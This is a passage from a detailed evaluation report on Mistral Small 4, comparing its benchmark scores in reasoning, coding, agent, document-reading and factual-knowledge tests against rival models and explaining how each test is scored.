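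Mistral may also have counted attempts differently. If it had reported pass@2, the better of two tries, instead of pass@1, a model with a first-try score of 44.7 percent could reach at most

1 − (1 − 0.447)² ≈ 0.69

and only if all the questions were equally hard for it. Three tries could produce 0.72. Mistral does not mention multiple tries, however, so this is only a possibility.

No single known difference explains the 27-point gap, but corrected answers, clearer instructions and a more lenient grader together might. Both testers may have honestly reported what they measured, but the two numbers can't both be the model's score under Artificial Analysis's rules. For comparing Small 4 with other models, 44.7 percent is the better figure, because Artificial Analysis wrote the test, published its procedure and used it for every model.

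Outside results fit Mistral's claim that Small 4 matches gpt-oss-120b on this test better than they fit the score Mistral reports. Wizwand's *Long Context Reasoning on AA-LCR*, which collects published results, lists two scores for gpt-oss-120b from January 2026, 45 and 48.3 percent. Small 4's 44.7 percent is slightly below both, but the difference is within the margin of error. These figures are consistent with a match, but not with a clear win for Small 4.

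### What reasoning mode adds

Artificial Analysis ran Small 4 on four of these tests in both reasoning and non-reasoning modes. The table gives its scores in percent, as Dataconomy republished them, and those of Magistral Small 1.2 from Design for Online. The last column shows the share of Small 4's wrong answers in non-reasoning mode that reasoning eliminated.

| Test | Magistral Small 1.2 | Small 4, non-reasoning | Small 4, reasoning | Gain in points | Errors removed |
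|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 66.3 | 57.1 | 76.9 | 19.8 | 46% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 6% |
| IFBench | 44.4 | 32.8 | 48.2 | 15.4 | 23% |
| AA-LCR | 16.3 | 21.3 | 44.7 | 23.4 | 30% |

Reasoning mode helped on every test. It cut errors by nearly half on GPQA Diamond but by only 6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, although the score there more than doubled. Many questions on that exam depend on specialist knowledge, and a model that lacks a fact usually can't derive it by reasoning for longer.

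With reasoning switched on, Small 4 gained the most points on AA-LCR. This gain was not certain in advance, because Artificial Analysis found in 2025 that some models without a reasoning mode, such as GPT-4.1, did better on the test than reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Reasoning is worth switching on when using Small 4 to get answers from long reports.

Small 4's reasoning mode beat Magistral Small 1.2, which always reasons, on all four tests. Its lead was 28 points on AA-LCR but under 4 points on IFBench, where the difference could be chance. Without reasoning, Small 4 lost to Magistral on three of the four tests. These results support the conclusion Mistral drew from the chart in The Decoder, at least for the smaller Magistral model.

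Artificial Analysis also tests the two modes under different settings. It sets the temperature to 0 for non-reasoning models and limits their answers to 16,384 tokens, while reasoning models may write as much as their developer allows. These differences probably had little effect on questions with short answers.

Marie also ran the compressed models with reasoning switched off, and the differences between them grew much larger. Qwen3.5 122B was the strongest by a wide margin, and Small 4 fell well behind. Marie cautions that such results mean little without a count of the tokens each model wrote, because some models reason at length in their answers even when their reasoning mode is off.

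## How well does it write code and work as an agent?

Mistral Small 4 writes short programs about as well as gpt-oss-120b, according to Mistral, but it did poorly when outside testers gave it longer jobs. In reasoning mode, it completed 17 percent of a set of difficult terminal tasks and solved 41 percent of simulated customer-service problems. In a comparison of office documents, it ranked far above Small 3.2 but below gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super and Qwen3.5 122B.

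To write a short program, a model reads a problem, produces the code and stops. An agent works in a loop, often dozens of times over: it takes an action, such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result and decides what to do next. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't undo its mistakes would complete a 20-step task only about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). This is a rough guide, because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, but it helps explain why a model can be good at short programs and poor at agent work.

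### LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench consists of programming puzzles from the competition websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The model typically writes a Python program that reads input and prints an answer, and it gets credit if the program produces the right output in every test. The benchmark's creators keep adding new puzzles, so testers can choose ones that appeared after a model's training.

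Mistral's launch chart puts Small 4 at 64 percent on LiveCodeBench and gpt-oss-120b at 63, according to Harsh Mishra (2026) in Analytics Vidhya's *Mistral Small 4*. Mishra's figures may not be exact, since he also gives 93 percent for AIME 2025, where LLM Stats lists 83.8. But Mistral AI's launch post also says that Small 4 outperforms gpt-oss-120b on LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat noted that, besides the two Qwen models, Claude Haiku in non-reasoning mode did better than Small 4.

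Vendors reported all of these scores, and a one-point lead is too small to mean much. On a set of 400 puzzles, for example, a score of 64 percent would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The chart therefore supports Mistral's claim that Small 4 matches gpt-oss-120b, but not that it surpasses that model.

Mishra also says Small 4's answers are less than a tenth as long as gpt-oss-120b's, but he pairs the score from Small 4's reasoning mode with the answer length from its non-reasoning mode.

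No outside tester has published a LiveCodeBench score for Small 4, which came out after Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark. Artificial Analysis did test Magistral Small 1.2 on it, and that model scored 72.3 percent, according to Design for Online. That is 8 points higher than Mistral's own figure for Small 4, even though Small 4 beats Magistral on every other coding and agent test that Artificial Analysis ran on both. The most likely explanation is that Mistral used a newer or harder set of problems.

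*LiveCodeBench*, from There's AI For That, lists developer-reported scores of 80.0 percent for Google's Gemma 4 and 93.5 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both from April 2026. Small 4's 64 percent is probably not comparable with either score, because each developer may have chosen different puzzles.

The nearest thing to an outside check is Marie's test of compressed models, where coding was Small 4's one strong area.

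### SciCode, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench

Artificial Analysis ran three other tests on Small 4 that cover coding or agent work. Dataconomy and Design for Online republished the same scores for its reasoning mode. The table also shows Small 4's non-reasoning scores from Dataconomy and Magistral Small 1.2's scores from Design for Online. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Type of work | Magistral Small 1.2 | Small 4, non-reasoning | Small 4, reasoning |
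|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Short programs | 35.2 | 28.1 | 38.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Agent | 4.5 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Agent | 27.8 | 18.4 | 41.2 |

**SciCode** tests whether a model can write the programs that scientists use. Its 288 subproblems come from 80 laboratory problems in 16 disciplines. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model receives the overall problem, some scientific background, the code for the earlier steps and the first line of the next function, and it has to write that function. In a simulation of moving particles, for example, the earlier code might set the starting positions, and the model might have to write the function that calculates the forces.

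With reasoning, Small 4 solved about 109 of the 288 subproblems. Its 3-point lead over Magistral Small 1.2 could be due to chance. The score may be slightly too low, because until September 2026 Artificial Analysis stopped each program after 60 seconds and so marked some slow but correct code as wrong. It has since raised the limit to 300 seconds.

**Terminal-Bench Hard** has 44 tasks that the model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. They include recovering a password, installing Windows XP, playing the text adventure *Zork* and modernising a program written in COBOL, a business language from 1959. For the COBOL task, the model would have to read the old code, write a replacement, run it and fix any errors. A task counts as solved only if the result passes all its tests.

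Artificial Analysis gives each model three attempts at each of 44 tasks, or 132 attempts in total. It stops an attempt after 100 rounds of commands or 1 million input tokens, and it found that these limits mostly cut off models that were stuck in a loop. Small 4 succeeded in 23 attempts with reasoning and 14 without it. Magistral Small 1.2 succeeded in 6. The difference between Small 4's two modes could be partly chance, because there are only 44 tasks.

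OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.4, scored 52.3 percent, three times Small 4's score, according to MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench Hard Benchmark*, at 65.9 percent.

**τ²-Bench Telecom** simulates calls to a phone company's technical support. The model plays the support agent, and another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, plays the customer. A customer might report that mobile data has stopped working. Only the customer can make some of the necessary changes, so the model has to explain what to check on the phone and respond to what the customer finds. The model succeeds only if the simulated phone works at the end.

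The test has 114 tasks with three attempts each. Small 4 succeeded in 141 of the 342 attempts with reasoning but only 63 without it. A company using the model for this kind of support should therefore switch reasoning on. The model would still fail on more than half of such calls, so a person would need to be available to take over.

Artificial Analysis also combined SciCode and Terminal-Bench Hard into a Coding Index. Small 4 scored 24.3 with reasoning and 16.4 without, compared with 14.8 for Magistral Small 1.2. These scores match an average that gives Terminal-Bench Hard twice the weight of SciCode, so most of Small 4's improvement over Magistral came from agent work rather than short programs.

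Vals AI's total of 29 percent for Small 4 is a composite and doesn't show how well the model codes.

### GDPval-AA

The launch statement that OKX reposted compares Small 4 with its three closest rivals on one test of agent work, GDPval-AA. This is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI developed with people who work in each field.

The tasks come from 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations in nine major industries, including finance, healthcare and government. An accountant's task might come with records and require a finished spreadsheet. Other tasks call for documents, slides or diagrams. The full collection has 1,320 tasks, according to Epoch AI, and Artificial Analysis uses the 220 that OpenAI made public.

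In OpenAI's version, a professional compares the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Artificial Analysis instead compares models with one another:

1. Each model receives the task and any files that come with it. It can run commands and search the web, and it works until it submits finished files. In the version that Small 4 took, it had up to 100 turns, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.
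2. Artificial Analysis takes two models' submissions for the same task, removes the names and shows them to a judge, which was then one of Google's Gemini models.
3. The judge picks the better submission or declares a tie.
4. A program turns the results of many such comparisons into Elo ratings.

AI judges may favour models from their own family. Artificial Analysis tested its judge, a Google model, for this bias, and neither Small 4 nor its three closest rivals come from Google anyway. A win means only that the judge preferred one submission to the other, and both could be too poor to use.

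Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, as archived on 18 March 2026, lists Small 4 at 872 with reasoning and 873 without. The launch statement gave 871 with reasoning. Reasoning made almost no difference on this test, although it more than doubled the model's score on τ²-Bench. Qwen3.5 122B's two modes were also nearly equal, at 1130 and 1127. But gpt-oss-120b rated 964 at high effort and 849 at low effort, so extra reasoning can help some models on this test.

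Small 4 scores 23 points above gpt-oss-120b set to low effort, which is within the margin of error, and clearly below gpt-oss-120b set to high effort.

On the leaderboard, Small 4 was level with the non-reasoning mode of Qwen3.5 9B, which has 9 billion parameters and a rating of 874. Qwen3.5 27B has less than a quarter of Small 4's parameters but rated much higher, at 1190 with reasoning. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of the cheaper proprietary models, rated 1173 with reasoning. Among Mistral's own models, Small 4 was about level with the coding model Devstral 2, at 876, and far ahead of Magistral Small 1.2, at 697.

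### What the Elo ratings mean

Elo ratings can be converted into expected win rates. Artificial Analysis describes its ratings as Bradley-Terry ratings, which come from a standard method for analysing pairwise contests, and it counts a tie as half a win for each side. The method gives every model a strength s, and model A's expected win rate against model B is

s_A / (s_A + s_B)

On the usual Elo scale, a model with rating R has the strength s = 10^(R/400). Putting this into the first formula and simplifying gives

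expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the model's own. The constant 400 comes from chess, and the win rates below assume that Artificial Analysis follows the same convention. A different constant would change the percentages but not the order of the models.

Against gpt-oss-120b, the gap is 962 − 871 = 91 points. Since 10^(91/400) is about 1.69, the expected win rate is 1/(1 + 1.69), or about 37 percent. The table shows the same calculation for the other models in the launch statement.

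| Opponent | Rating | Gap | Small 4's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B (reasoning) | 1130 | 259 | 18% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (reasoning) | 1021 | 150 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | 962 | 91 | 37% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 880 | 9 | 49% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 339 | −532 | 96% |

By these ratings, Small 4 would produce the better document more than a third of the time against gpt-oss-120b, but less than a fifth of the time against Qwen3.5 122B. Each rating has a margin of error of roughly 30 points, which puts the win rate against gpt-oss-120b between about 32 and 43 percent, so Small 4 is behind even at the top of that range. The 9-point gap between Small 4 and Mistral Large 3 is too small to matter.

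The launch statement also describes Small 4's rating as "more than double the Elo of Small 3.2". The ratings are 871 and 339, so the arithmetic is right, but the ratio has no meaning because an Elo scale has no natural zero. Only the gap between two ratings affects the expected win rate. Artificial Analysis fixed GPT-5.1 without reasoning at 1000. If it had chosen 2000, the same results would have put Small 4 at 1871, only 40 percent above Small 3.2 at 1339. The gap would still be 532 points and the expected win rate still 96 percent.

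That win rate better describes the improvement, which is large. The judge would prefer Small 4's work to its predecessor's almost every time.

### Newer agent tests

Small 4's 871 from March is not comparable with newer ratings because Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale twice. In June 2026, it set the work of human experts at 1000, and in September it switched to a scale on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is rated 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866.

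Small 4 has done badly on the tests that replaced the older ones. The coding quarter of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index now consists of two agent tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Small 4 scores 4 on the whole index, which means less than 4.5 before rounding. Even if all of those points came from coding, its average on the two tests would be below 18 percent. The average is probably much lower, since other tests likely contributed some of the points. The best model in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 67.2 percent on that test.

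Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for different kinds of professional work, which combine agent tests such as GDPval-AA with tests of knowledge and document reading. In October 2026, Small 4 scored 10 in finance and accounting, 7 in strategy and operations and 13 in law, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Mistral Small 4*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort, scored 55, 57 and 59. Astra is a much more expensive model, so this comparison shows how far Small 4 is from the leaders rather than from its rivals.

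### Hands-on trials

Mishra also tested Small 4 himself, giving it three short tasks in the test area of Mistral's website. He does not say which mode he used.

For the business task, Mishra described a software company with three subscription tiers:

| Tier | Users | Monthly price | Churn (customers lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12,000 | $5 | 18% |
| Standard | 7,500 | $12 | 9% |
| Premium | 2,000 | $25 | 3% |

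The model had to calculate each tier's monthly revenue, name the tier most at risk and recommend one change. The correct revenues are $60,000, $90,000 and $50,000. Mishra reports that the model calculated them correctly and chose the Basic tier because of its high churn. This choice is sound because Basic also loses the most revenue, $10,800 compared with $8,100 for Standard and $1,500 for Premium. Mishra also praised the recommendation as creative and well supported.

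In the coding task, the model had to identify and fix a bug in a Python function meant to average a list of numbers, and suggest an improvement. The function adds up the positions in the list instead of the numbers, so for the list 10, 20, 30 it adds 0, 1 and 2 and returns 1 instead of 20. Mishra shows the model's answer in a screenshot but does not evaluate it.

In the writing task, the model had to turn a blunt email about a late dataset into a polite but firm one of fewer than 120 words. Mishra was fully satisfied with the result. The model kept the point that the delay was blocking work and added a placeholder for a deadline, which the original lacked.

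Mishra judged both of Small 4's attempts successful, but two successes are weak evidence of reliability. A model that succeeded at such tasks only 22 percent of the time would still pass two in a row about 5 percent of the time. The tasks were also easy, and Mishra did not give them to any other model, so they can't show whether Small 4 is better or worse than its rivals. They also didn't require the model to use tools or work through a long series of steps, where it did worst in Artificial Analysis's tests.

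## How well does it read images and documents?

Mistral Small 4 is better at answering questions about a document than at copying out its text. It scored 57 percent on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, compared with 75 percent for Qwen3.5 122B. Nanonets, a company that sells document software, ranks it 15th of 29 models for document work, behind a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Mistral Small 4 did poorly on old and handwritten pages.

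A model may need to find only one number to answer a question about an invoice. Transcribing the invoice, known as optical character recognition (OCR), requires it to get every character right, in the right order, and rebuild any tables. Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026) tested 45 open-weight models on 13 document tasks in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* and found that such skills are largely separate. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 after they adjusted for each model's overall quality. They also found a trade-off between transcription and extracting meaning.

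Larger models did not always do better either. The two best models in that study were Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, ahead of one with 235 billion. However, Qwen3.5 122B wrote most of the reference answers, which may have favoured related models.

Small 4 has an image encoder, a component that turns pictures into lists of numbers for the language model. According to vLLM's guide, the encoder works with images of 1,540 by 1,540 pixels and cuts them into up to 12,100 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. An A4 page shrunk to 1,540 pixels high has about 132 dots per inch, less than half the 300 commonly used for OCR scans. Ordinary print is still legible at that resolution, but very small type may not be.

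### MMMU-Pro

MMMU-Pro has questions from 30 academic disciplines, each with an image such as a circuit diagram, a medical scan or a sheet of music. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* describes it as a version of an older test, MMMU, designed to prevent shortcuts and guessing. Its creators removed questions that models could answer without the picture and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, so random guessing scores little more than 10 percent.

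According to the launch statement that OKX reposted, Small 4 scored 57 percent in reasoning mode, Mistral Large 3 scored 56 percent and Qwen3.5 122B scored 75 percent. The test has about 1,700 questions, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, so Small 4's lead over Large 3 could be chance, but the 18-point gap to Qwen is too large to be.

Of Mistral Small 4's three closest rivals, only Qwen3.5 122B can read images, and it does so much better than Small 4. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, accept only text. By November 2026, the best score on MMMU-Pro was 89 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

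Mistral AI has published little to compare these results with. In the text of its launch post, the company promises document parsing and visual analysis but gives no scores for either. The model card has two sample programs that use images. In one, the model solves the equations on a mathematics worksheet, and in the other it recommends a move in a video-game battle. Mistral AI does not report how well the model did on either task.

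### The Nanonets leaderboard

Nanonets' *Intelligent Document Processing Leaderboard* averages the results of three tests. The table shows its results as of 30 May 2026 for Small 4, some cheaper or smaller rivals, and GPT-4.1, an older and more expensive OpenAI model.

| Model | Overall | OlmOCR Bench | OmniDocBench | IDP Core Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76.7 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 76.2 |
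| GPT-5 mini | 75.2 | 69.9 | 82.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 72.5 | 75.4 | 67.6 | 74.5 |
| **Mistral Small 4** | **71.5** | **69.6** | **76.4** | **68.5** |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 79.6 | 72.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 69.5 | 58.7 | 78.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.0 | 49.4 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 54.8 | 35.2 | 63.4 | 65.8 |

The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-4o mini or Qwen3.5 122B. Mistral's own 8-billion-parameter model, Ministral 8B, beats Small 4 on two of the three tests.

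Nanonets has a commercial interest in the results. Its OCR-3 model leads the table with 85.9, and its article about the leaderboard recommends another of its products on price. But other organisations built two of the three tests, and OCR-3 came seventh on the one Nanonets built. Nanonets has also published its code and every model's output, so anyone can check them. It has no obvious reason to favour one outside model over another, so the conflict of interest matters less for Small 4's position among its rivals than for the top of the table.

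Nanonets does not say which mode of Small 4 it ran.

### OlmOCR Bench

The Allen Institute for AI created this benchmark, which has 7,010 pass-or-fail checks on transcribed pages. The model receives an image of a page and returns structured text. A program then checks details such as whether a formula is correct or paragraphs are in the right order. The table gives scores from Nanonets' *OlmOCR Bench* as of 5 April 2026. The last column shows the best score any model achieved in each category.

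| Category | Small 4 | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 8B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 84.0 | 86.3 | 79.3 | 94.2 |
| Multi-column pages | 82.4 | 83.4 | 82.4 | 87.6 |
| Formulas in old scans | 77.5 | 82.5 | 62.9 | 88.9 |
| Long or tiny text | 71.3 | 84.8 | 56.6 | 93.4 |
| Formulas in research papers | 64.2 | 86.0 | 48.9 | 89.2 |
| Headers and footers | 41.3 | 48.8 | 53.0 | 96.8 |
| Old scans | 36.5 | 46.8 | 27.9 | 51.9 |

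Small 4 scored lowest on old scans and on headers and footers, but both scores look worse than they are. Old scans are hard for every model, and even the best one passed barely half the checks. In the headers and footers category, models earn credit for leaving out page numbers and similar text at the edges of the page, so a model that copies everything fails. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4 scored only 20.1 there, while Mistral's old Pixtral 12B, one of the worst models overall, scored 72.8.

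Formulas in research papers are a more serious weakness. Small 4 trails Qwen3.5 9B by 22 points there, and by more than 13 points on long or tiny text. It nearly matches Qwen on tables and columns, so it would suit a company report better than a physics paper.

Small 4's total of 69.6 is an average of eight categories, but Nanonets lists only seven. Those seven average 65.3, so the missing score must be close to 100. The missing category is probably the basic check in Allen AI's test that the output is readable and does not repeat itself endlessly.

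### OmniDocBench

OmniDocBench has 1,355 pages from papers, books, slides, exams, newspapers and magazines. Nanonets' *OmniDocBench* gives the formula for the total:

score = ((1 − text edit distance) × 100 + table score + formula score) / 3

The edit distance is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the model's text, divided by the text's length. If a model reads "Total: 1,250" as "Total: 1,280", one of the 12 characters is wrong, so the distance is 0.083. A one-letter spelling mistake would add just as much to the distance, although the wrong total could matter far more to an accountant.

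Small 4 has an edit distance of 0.242, or about 24 corrections per 100 characters. Ministral 8B needs about 16 and GPT-5 mini about 14. Some of these corrections may fix formatting or the order of text blocks rather than misread letters.

The benchmark represents each table as a tree, with rows as branches and cells as leaves, and measures how much the model's tree differs from the correct one. Small 4 scored 75.1 on tables, or 82.7 when only the layout counted, so it often got the layout right but put the wrong contents in a cell. It scored 78.3 on formulas. Its total score is the average, (75.8 + 75.1 + 78.3) / 3, or 76.4.

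Mistral AI reports that OCR 4, its specialised model for this kind of work, scored 85.20 on OlmOCR Bench and 93.07 on OmniDocBench, though it warns that annotation errors and formatting differences affect automated scores like these. Even though the figures are the vendor's own, the gap is wide enough that a customer who only needs transcription should probably try OCR 4 first.

### IDP Core Bench

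Nanonets built this test from about 2,000 invoices, receipts, forms and handwritten documents. It has four parts, and the difference between reading a page and understanding it is clearest here. These are the results in Nanonets' *IDP Core Bench*:

| Part | Small 4 | Rank of 27 | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 77.9 | 4 | 79.5 | 65.0 |
| Extracting fields, such as a date or total | 78.3 | 21 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
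| Reading tables | 67.6 | 19 | 76.6 | 69.5 |
| Transcribing print and handwriting | 57.4 | 24 | 65.5 | 73.0 |

Small 4 came fourth at answering questions, ahead of much larger models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 64.4. At transcription it came fourth from last. Twenty models, including GPT-5 nano, did better at field extraction. Nanonets' page on Small 4 lists field extraction among the model's strengths, but it compares the model's scores only with one another.

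The four parts average 70.3, but Nanonets publishes a total of 68.5. Using 70.3 would raise Small 4's overall score to about 72.1, and it would still rank 15th.

Nanonets reports in its article on the leaderboard that models extracting data from handwritten forms tend to fill in blank fields, inventing a name or a date. Businesses that use Small 4 to process forms have reason to check for this, since an invented date looks just like a real one.

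### Did it beat GPT-4.1?

Stewart says in *Mistral Small 4 Beats GPT-4.1 on Document Understanding* that the model beat GPT-4.1 in a category of BenchLM, a benchmarking website. He repeats the claim in *Mistral Small 4 Hype vs. Reality*, calling it "a real result on a real benchmark". Neither article gives a score for either model, and no BenchLM result supporting the claim has turned up.

The Nanonets leaderboard may be the real origin. Small 4 leads GPT-4.1 there by 71.5 to 68.0 overall, but that lead comes entirely from OlmOCR Bench. GPT-4.1 scores higher on OmniDocBench and IDP Core Bench.

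That lead comes partly from how the scores were calculated. In the April results, GPT-4.1's OlmOCR total of 54.0 is the average of its seven listed categories, while Small 4's total also includes an eighth, where it scored almost 100. If both models were scored on the same seven categories, Small 4 would lead OlmOCR Bench by 65.3 to 54.0, and the overall scores would be practically tied at 70.1 and 69.5. GPT-4.1's OlmOCR score has also fallen, from 55.5 in an earlier Nanonets table to 49.4 in May, while Small 4's has stayed the same.

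Small 4's one clear win over GPT-4.1 in these results was at answering questions about documents, where it scored 77.9 to GPT-4.1's 63.0. The claim that it "beats GPT-4.1 on document understanding" is defensible for that task but not for document work in general.

### Old and handwritten pages

An outside tester tried Small 4 on difficult documents the day after its release. *socOCRbench* is a private set of 280 full-page images of the kind that social scientists work with, such as handwritten census records, old logbooks and worn administrative forms. The prompt asks the model to transcribe all the text exactly as written. The score is

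similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

where 1 is a perfect copy. On 17 March 2026, Small 4 scored 0.314, compared with 0.440 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and 0.298 for the even cheaper GPT-5.4 nano. A score of 0.314 corresponds to about 69 corrections per 100 characters, so the average transcript was close to useless.

By May, the results also included Qwen3.5 122B. The table shows text similarity for different kinds of pages.

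| Pages | Small 4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed text | 0.471 | 0.618 | 0.734 |
| Handwritten text | 0.225 | 0.409 | 0.589 |
| Handwritten tables | 0.369 | 0.298 | 0.455 |
| Western Europe | 0.483 | 0.600 | 0.713 |
| East Asia | 0.058 | 0.259 | 0.550 |

The two rivals ran without reasoning, so reasoning gave them no advantage. Small 4 did best on Western European pages and failed almost completely on East Asian ones. Even on printed text, it was far behind Qwen3.5 122B.

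The benchmark's total score now gives equal weight to text similarity, a second measure of text overlap and a table score. Small 4 scores 0.319 and GPT-5.4 mini 0.250, the reverse of their order in March. Small 4 did not improve, but GPT-5.4 mini scored below zero on tables. The full GPT-5.4 was close to zero in most settings, which suggests a problem with the format of both models' answers. For running text, the March comparison is the better guide. Qwen3.5 122B leads on both measures, with a total of 0.575, and a Mistral OCR model scored 0.447.

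### Faults in the model or in the software?

Some people who ran Small 4 on their own machines could not use images at all. A user on vLLM's discussion forum reported that version 0.23.0 of the software crashed on launch with an image error but started normally with image input switched off. A reply, apparently automated, traced the crash to a known bug in versions 0.22.1 and 0.23.0. At startup, vLLM runs a trial image through the code that prepares images for the model, and these versions left out a setting that the code needs.

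This was a software fault, since the crash happened before the model received any picture from the user. The reply recommended a version older than 0.22.1. Anyone who wants reasoning and tool calls as well as image input also needs at least version 0.20.0, because of the older bugs with those two features.

However, the vLLM bug cannot explain the model's weak test results. Artificial Analysis used Mistral's own API. The *socOCRbench* run went through OpenRouter, which passes requests to model hosts, and Mistral was the only company hosting the model at launch. Mistral's servers could have had faults in the first days, but Small 4's text similarity on *socOCRbench* was still 0.314 in the May results, and its OlmOCR score did not change between April and the end of May.

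## How much does it know, in which languages, and how often does it invent answers?

Mistral Small 4 scored −30 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, beating its three closest rivals at launch. It led because it gave fewer wrong answers, not because it gave more correct ones, and it still got about half of the questions wrong. On a test of Polish language and culture it scored 56.3 percent, ranking 101st of 165 models but well ahead of an older Mistral Small.

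### How AA-Omniscience works

Most knowledge tests count only the right answers, so a model loses nothing by guessing. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test that their company, Artificial Analysis, designed to penalise guesses. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. Artificial Analysis also tried the questions on models from many leading labs to make sure the final set was hard.

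The model has to answer from memory, without documents or web search. Its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorts the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

| Response | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
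| 24.8 | Correct | +1 |
| 25 | Partly correct | 0 |
| 28.0 | Incorrect | −1 |
| "I'm not certain" | Not attempted | 0 |

The total runs from −100 to 100:

score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A model that declined every question would score 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this useless model would have come fourth among the first 36 they tested, since only three scored above zero.

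Artificial Analysis also reports the two things that the score combines. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions it got right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

A hallucination rate of 70 percent means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 70 percent of the time, not that 70 percent of all its answers were wrong.

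### Why Small 4 led its rivals

In the launch statement that OKX reposted, Small 4 scored −30 in reasoning mode, Qwen3.5 122B −40, Nemotron 3 Super −42 and gpt-oss-120b −50. With 6,000 questions, the standard error of such a score is about 1 point, so chance can't explain Small 4's 10-point lead over Qwen3.5 122B.

The statement cites these scores as evidence that Small 4 hallucinates less than its peers, but the scores alone don't prove it. Suppose one model gets 25 of 100 questions right and 55 wrong, and declines the other 20, for a score of −30. A second model answers everything, gets 30 right and 70 wrong, and scores −40. The second model knows more, but the first scores higher because it declines some questions. A third model that answers everything but knows more than either could also score −30, with 35 right and 65 wrong.

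Small 4 resembles the first model in this example. OpenRouter, which republishes Artificial Analysis's results, lists 21.7 percent accuracy and a 66.5 percent hallucination rate for Small 4's reasoning mode. The hallucination rate applies only to the 78.3 percent of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 52.1 percent of all questions wrongly. Subtracting that from its accuracy gives −30.4, which matches the launch score.

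Its rivals were about as accurate or slightly more so. OpenRouter lists an accuracy of 21.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b, practically the same as Small 4's, 24.4 percent for Qwen3.5 122B, and 24.3 percent for Nemotron 3 Super. But all three had hallucination rates of 87 percent or more. The table shows what these rates mean for the full set of questions, in percent. The middle columns and the scores are calculated from OpenRouter's figures.

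| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 4 (reasoning) | 21.7 | 52.1 | 26.2 | 66.5 | −30 |
| Qwen3.5 122B (reasoning) | 24.4 | 65.8 | 9.8 | 87.1 | −41 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (reasoning) | 24.3 | 65.9 | 9.8 | 87.0 | −42 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | 21.8 | 71.0 | 7.2 | 90.8 | −49 |
| Small 4 (non-reasoning) | 16.6 | 65.1 | 18.3 | 78.0 | −48 |

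The scores for Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b each differ from those in the launch statement by about a point. Doubleword lists slightly different figures for Nemotron 3 Super, 23 percent accuracy and an 85 percent hallucination rate, but these also give a score of −42.

Small 4's whole lead therefore comes from its lower hallucination rate. If it had given wrong answers as readily as Qwen3.5 122B, it would have scored about −47, below both Qwen and Nemotron.

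The lead also depends on reasoning mode. Without reasoning, Small 4 gets fewer questions right and more wrong, and its score drops to about −48, close to gpt-oss-120b's at high effort. For anyone who chooses Small 4 because it invents fewer answers, it makes sense to leave reasoning on, even for simple factual questions.

The four models know about the same amount, which is unsurprising because they have similar total parameter counts. Artificial Analysis' announcement of the test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that larger models tend to know more but are not always more reliable.

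### How much is the lower hallucination rate worth?

The scoring rule treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right answer is good. Users may see this differently. In a pub quiz, a wrong guess costs nothing, and Qwen3.5 122B would be the better choice because it gets more answers right. A wrong figure in a legal document could do far more harm than a right one does good. If a wrong answer costs k points instead of 1, the two models' scores are

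Small 4: 21.7 − 52.1k

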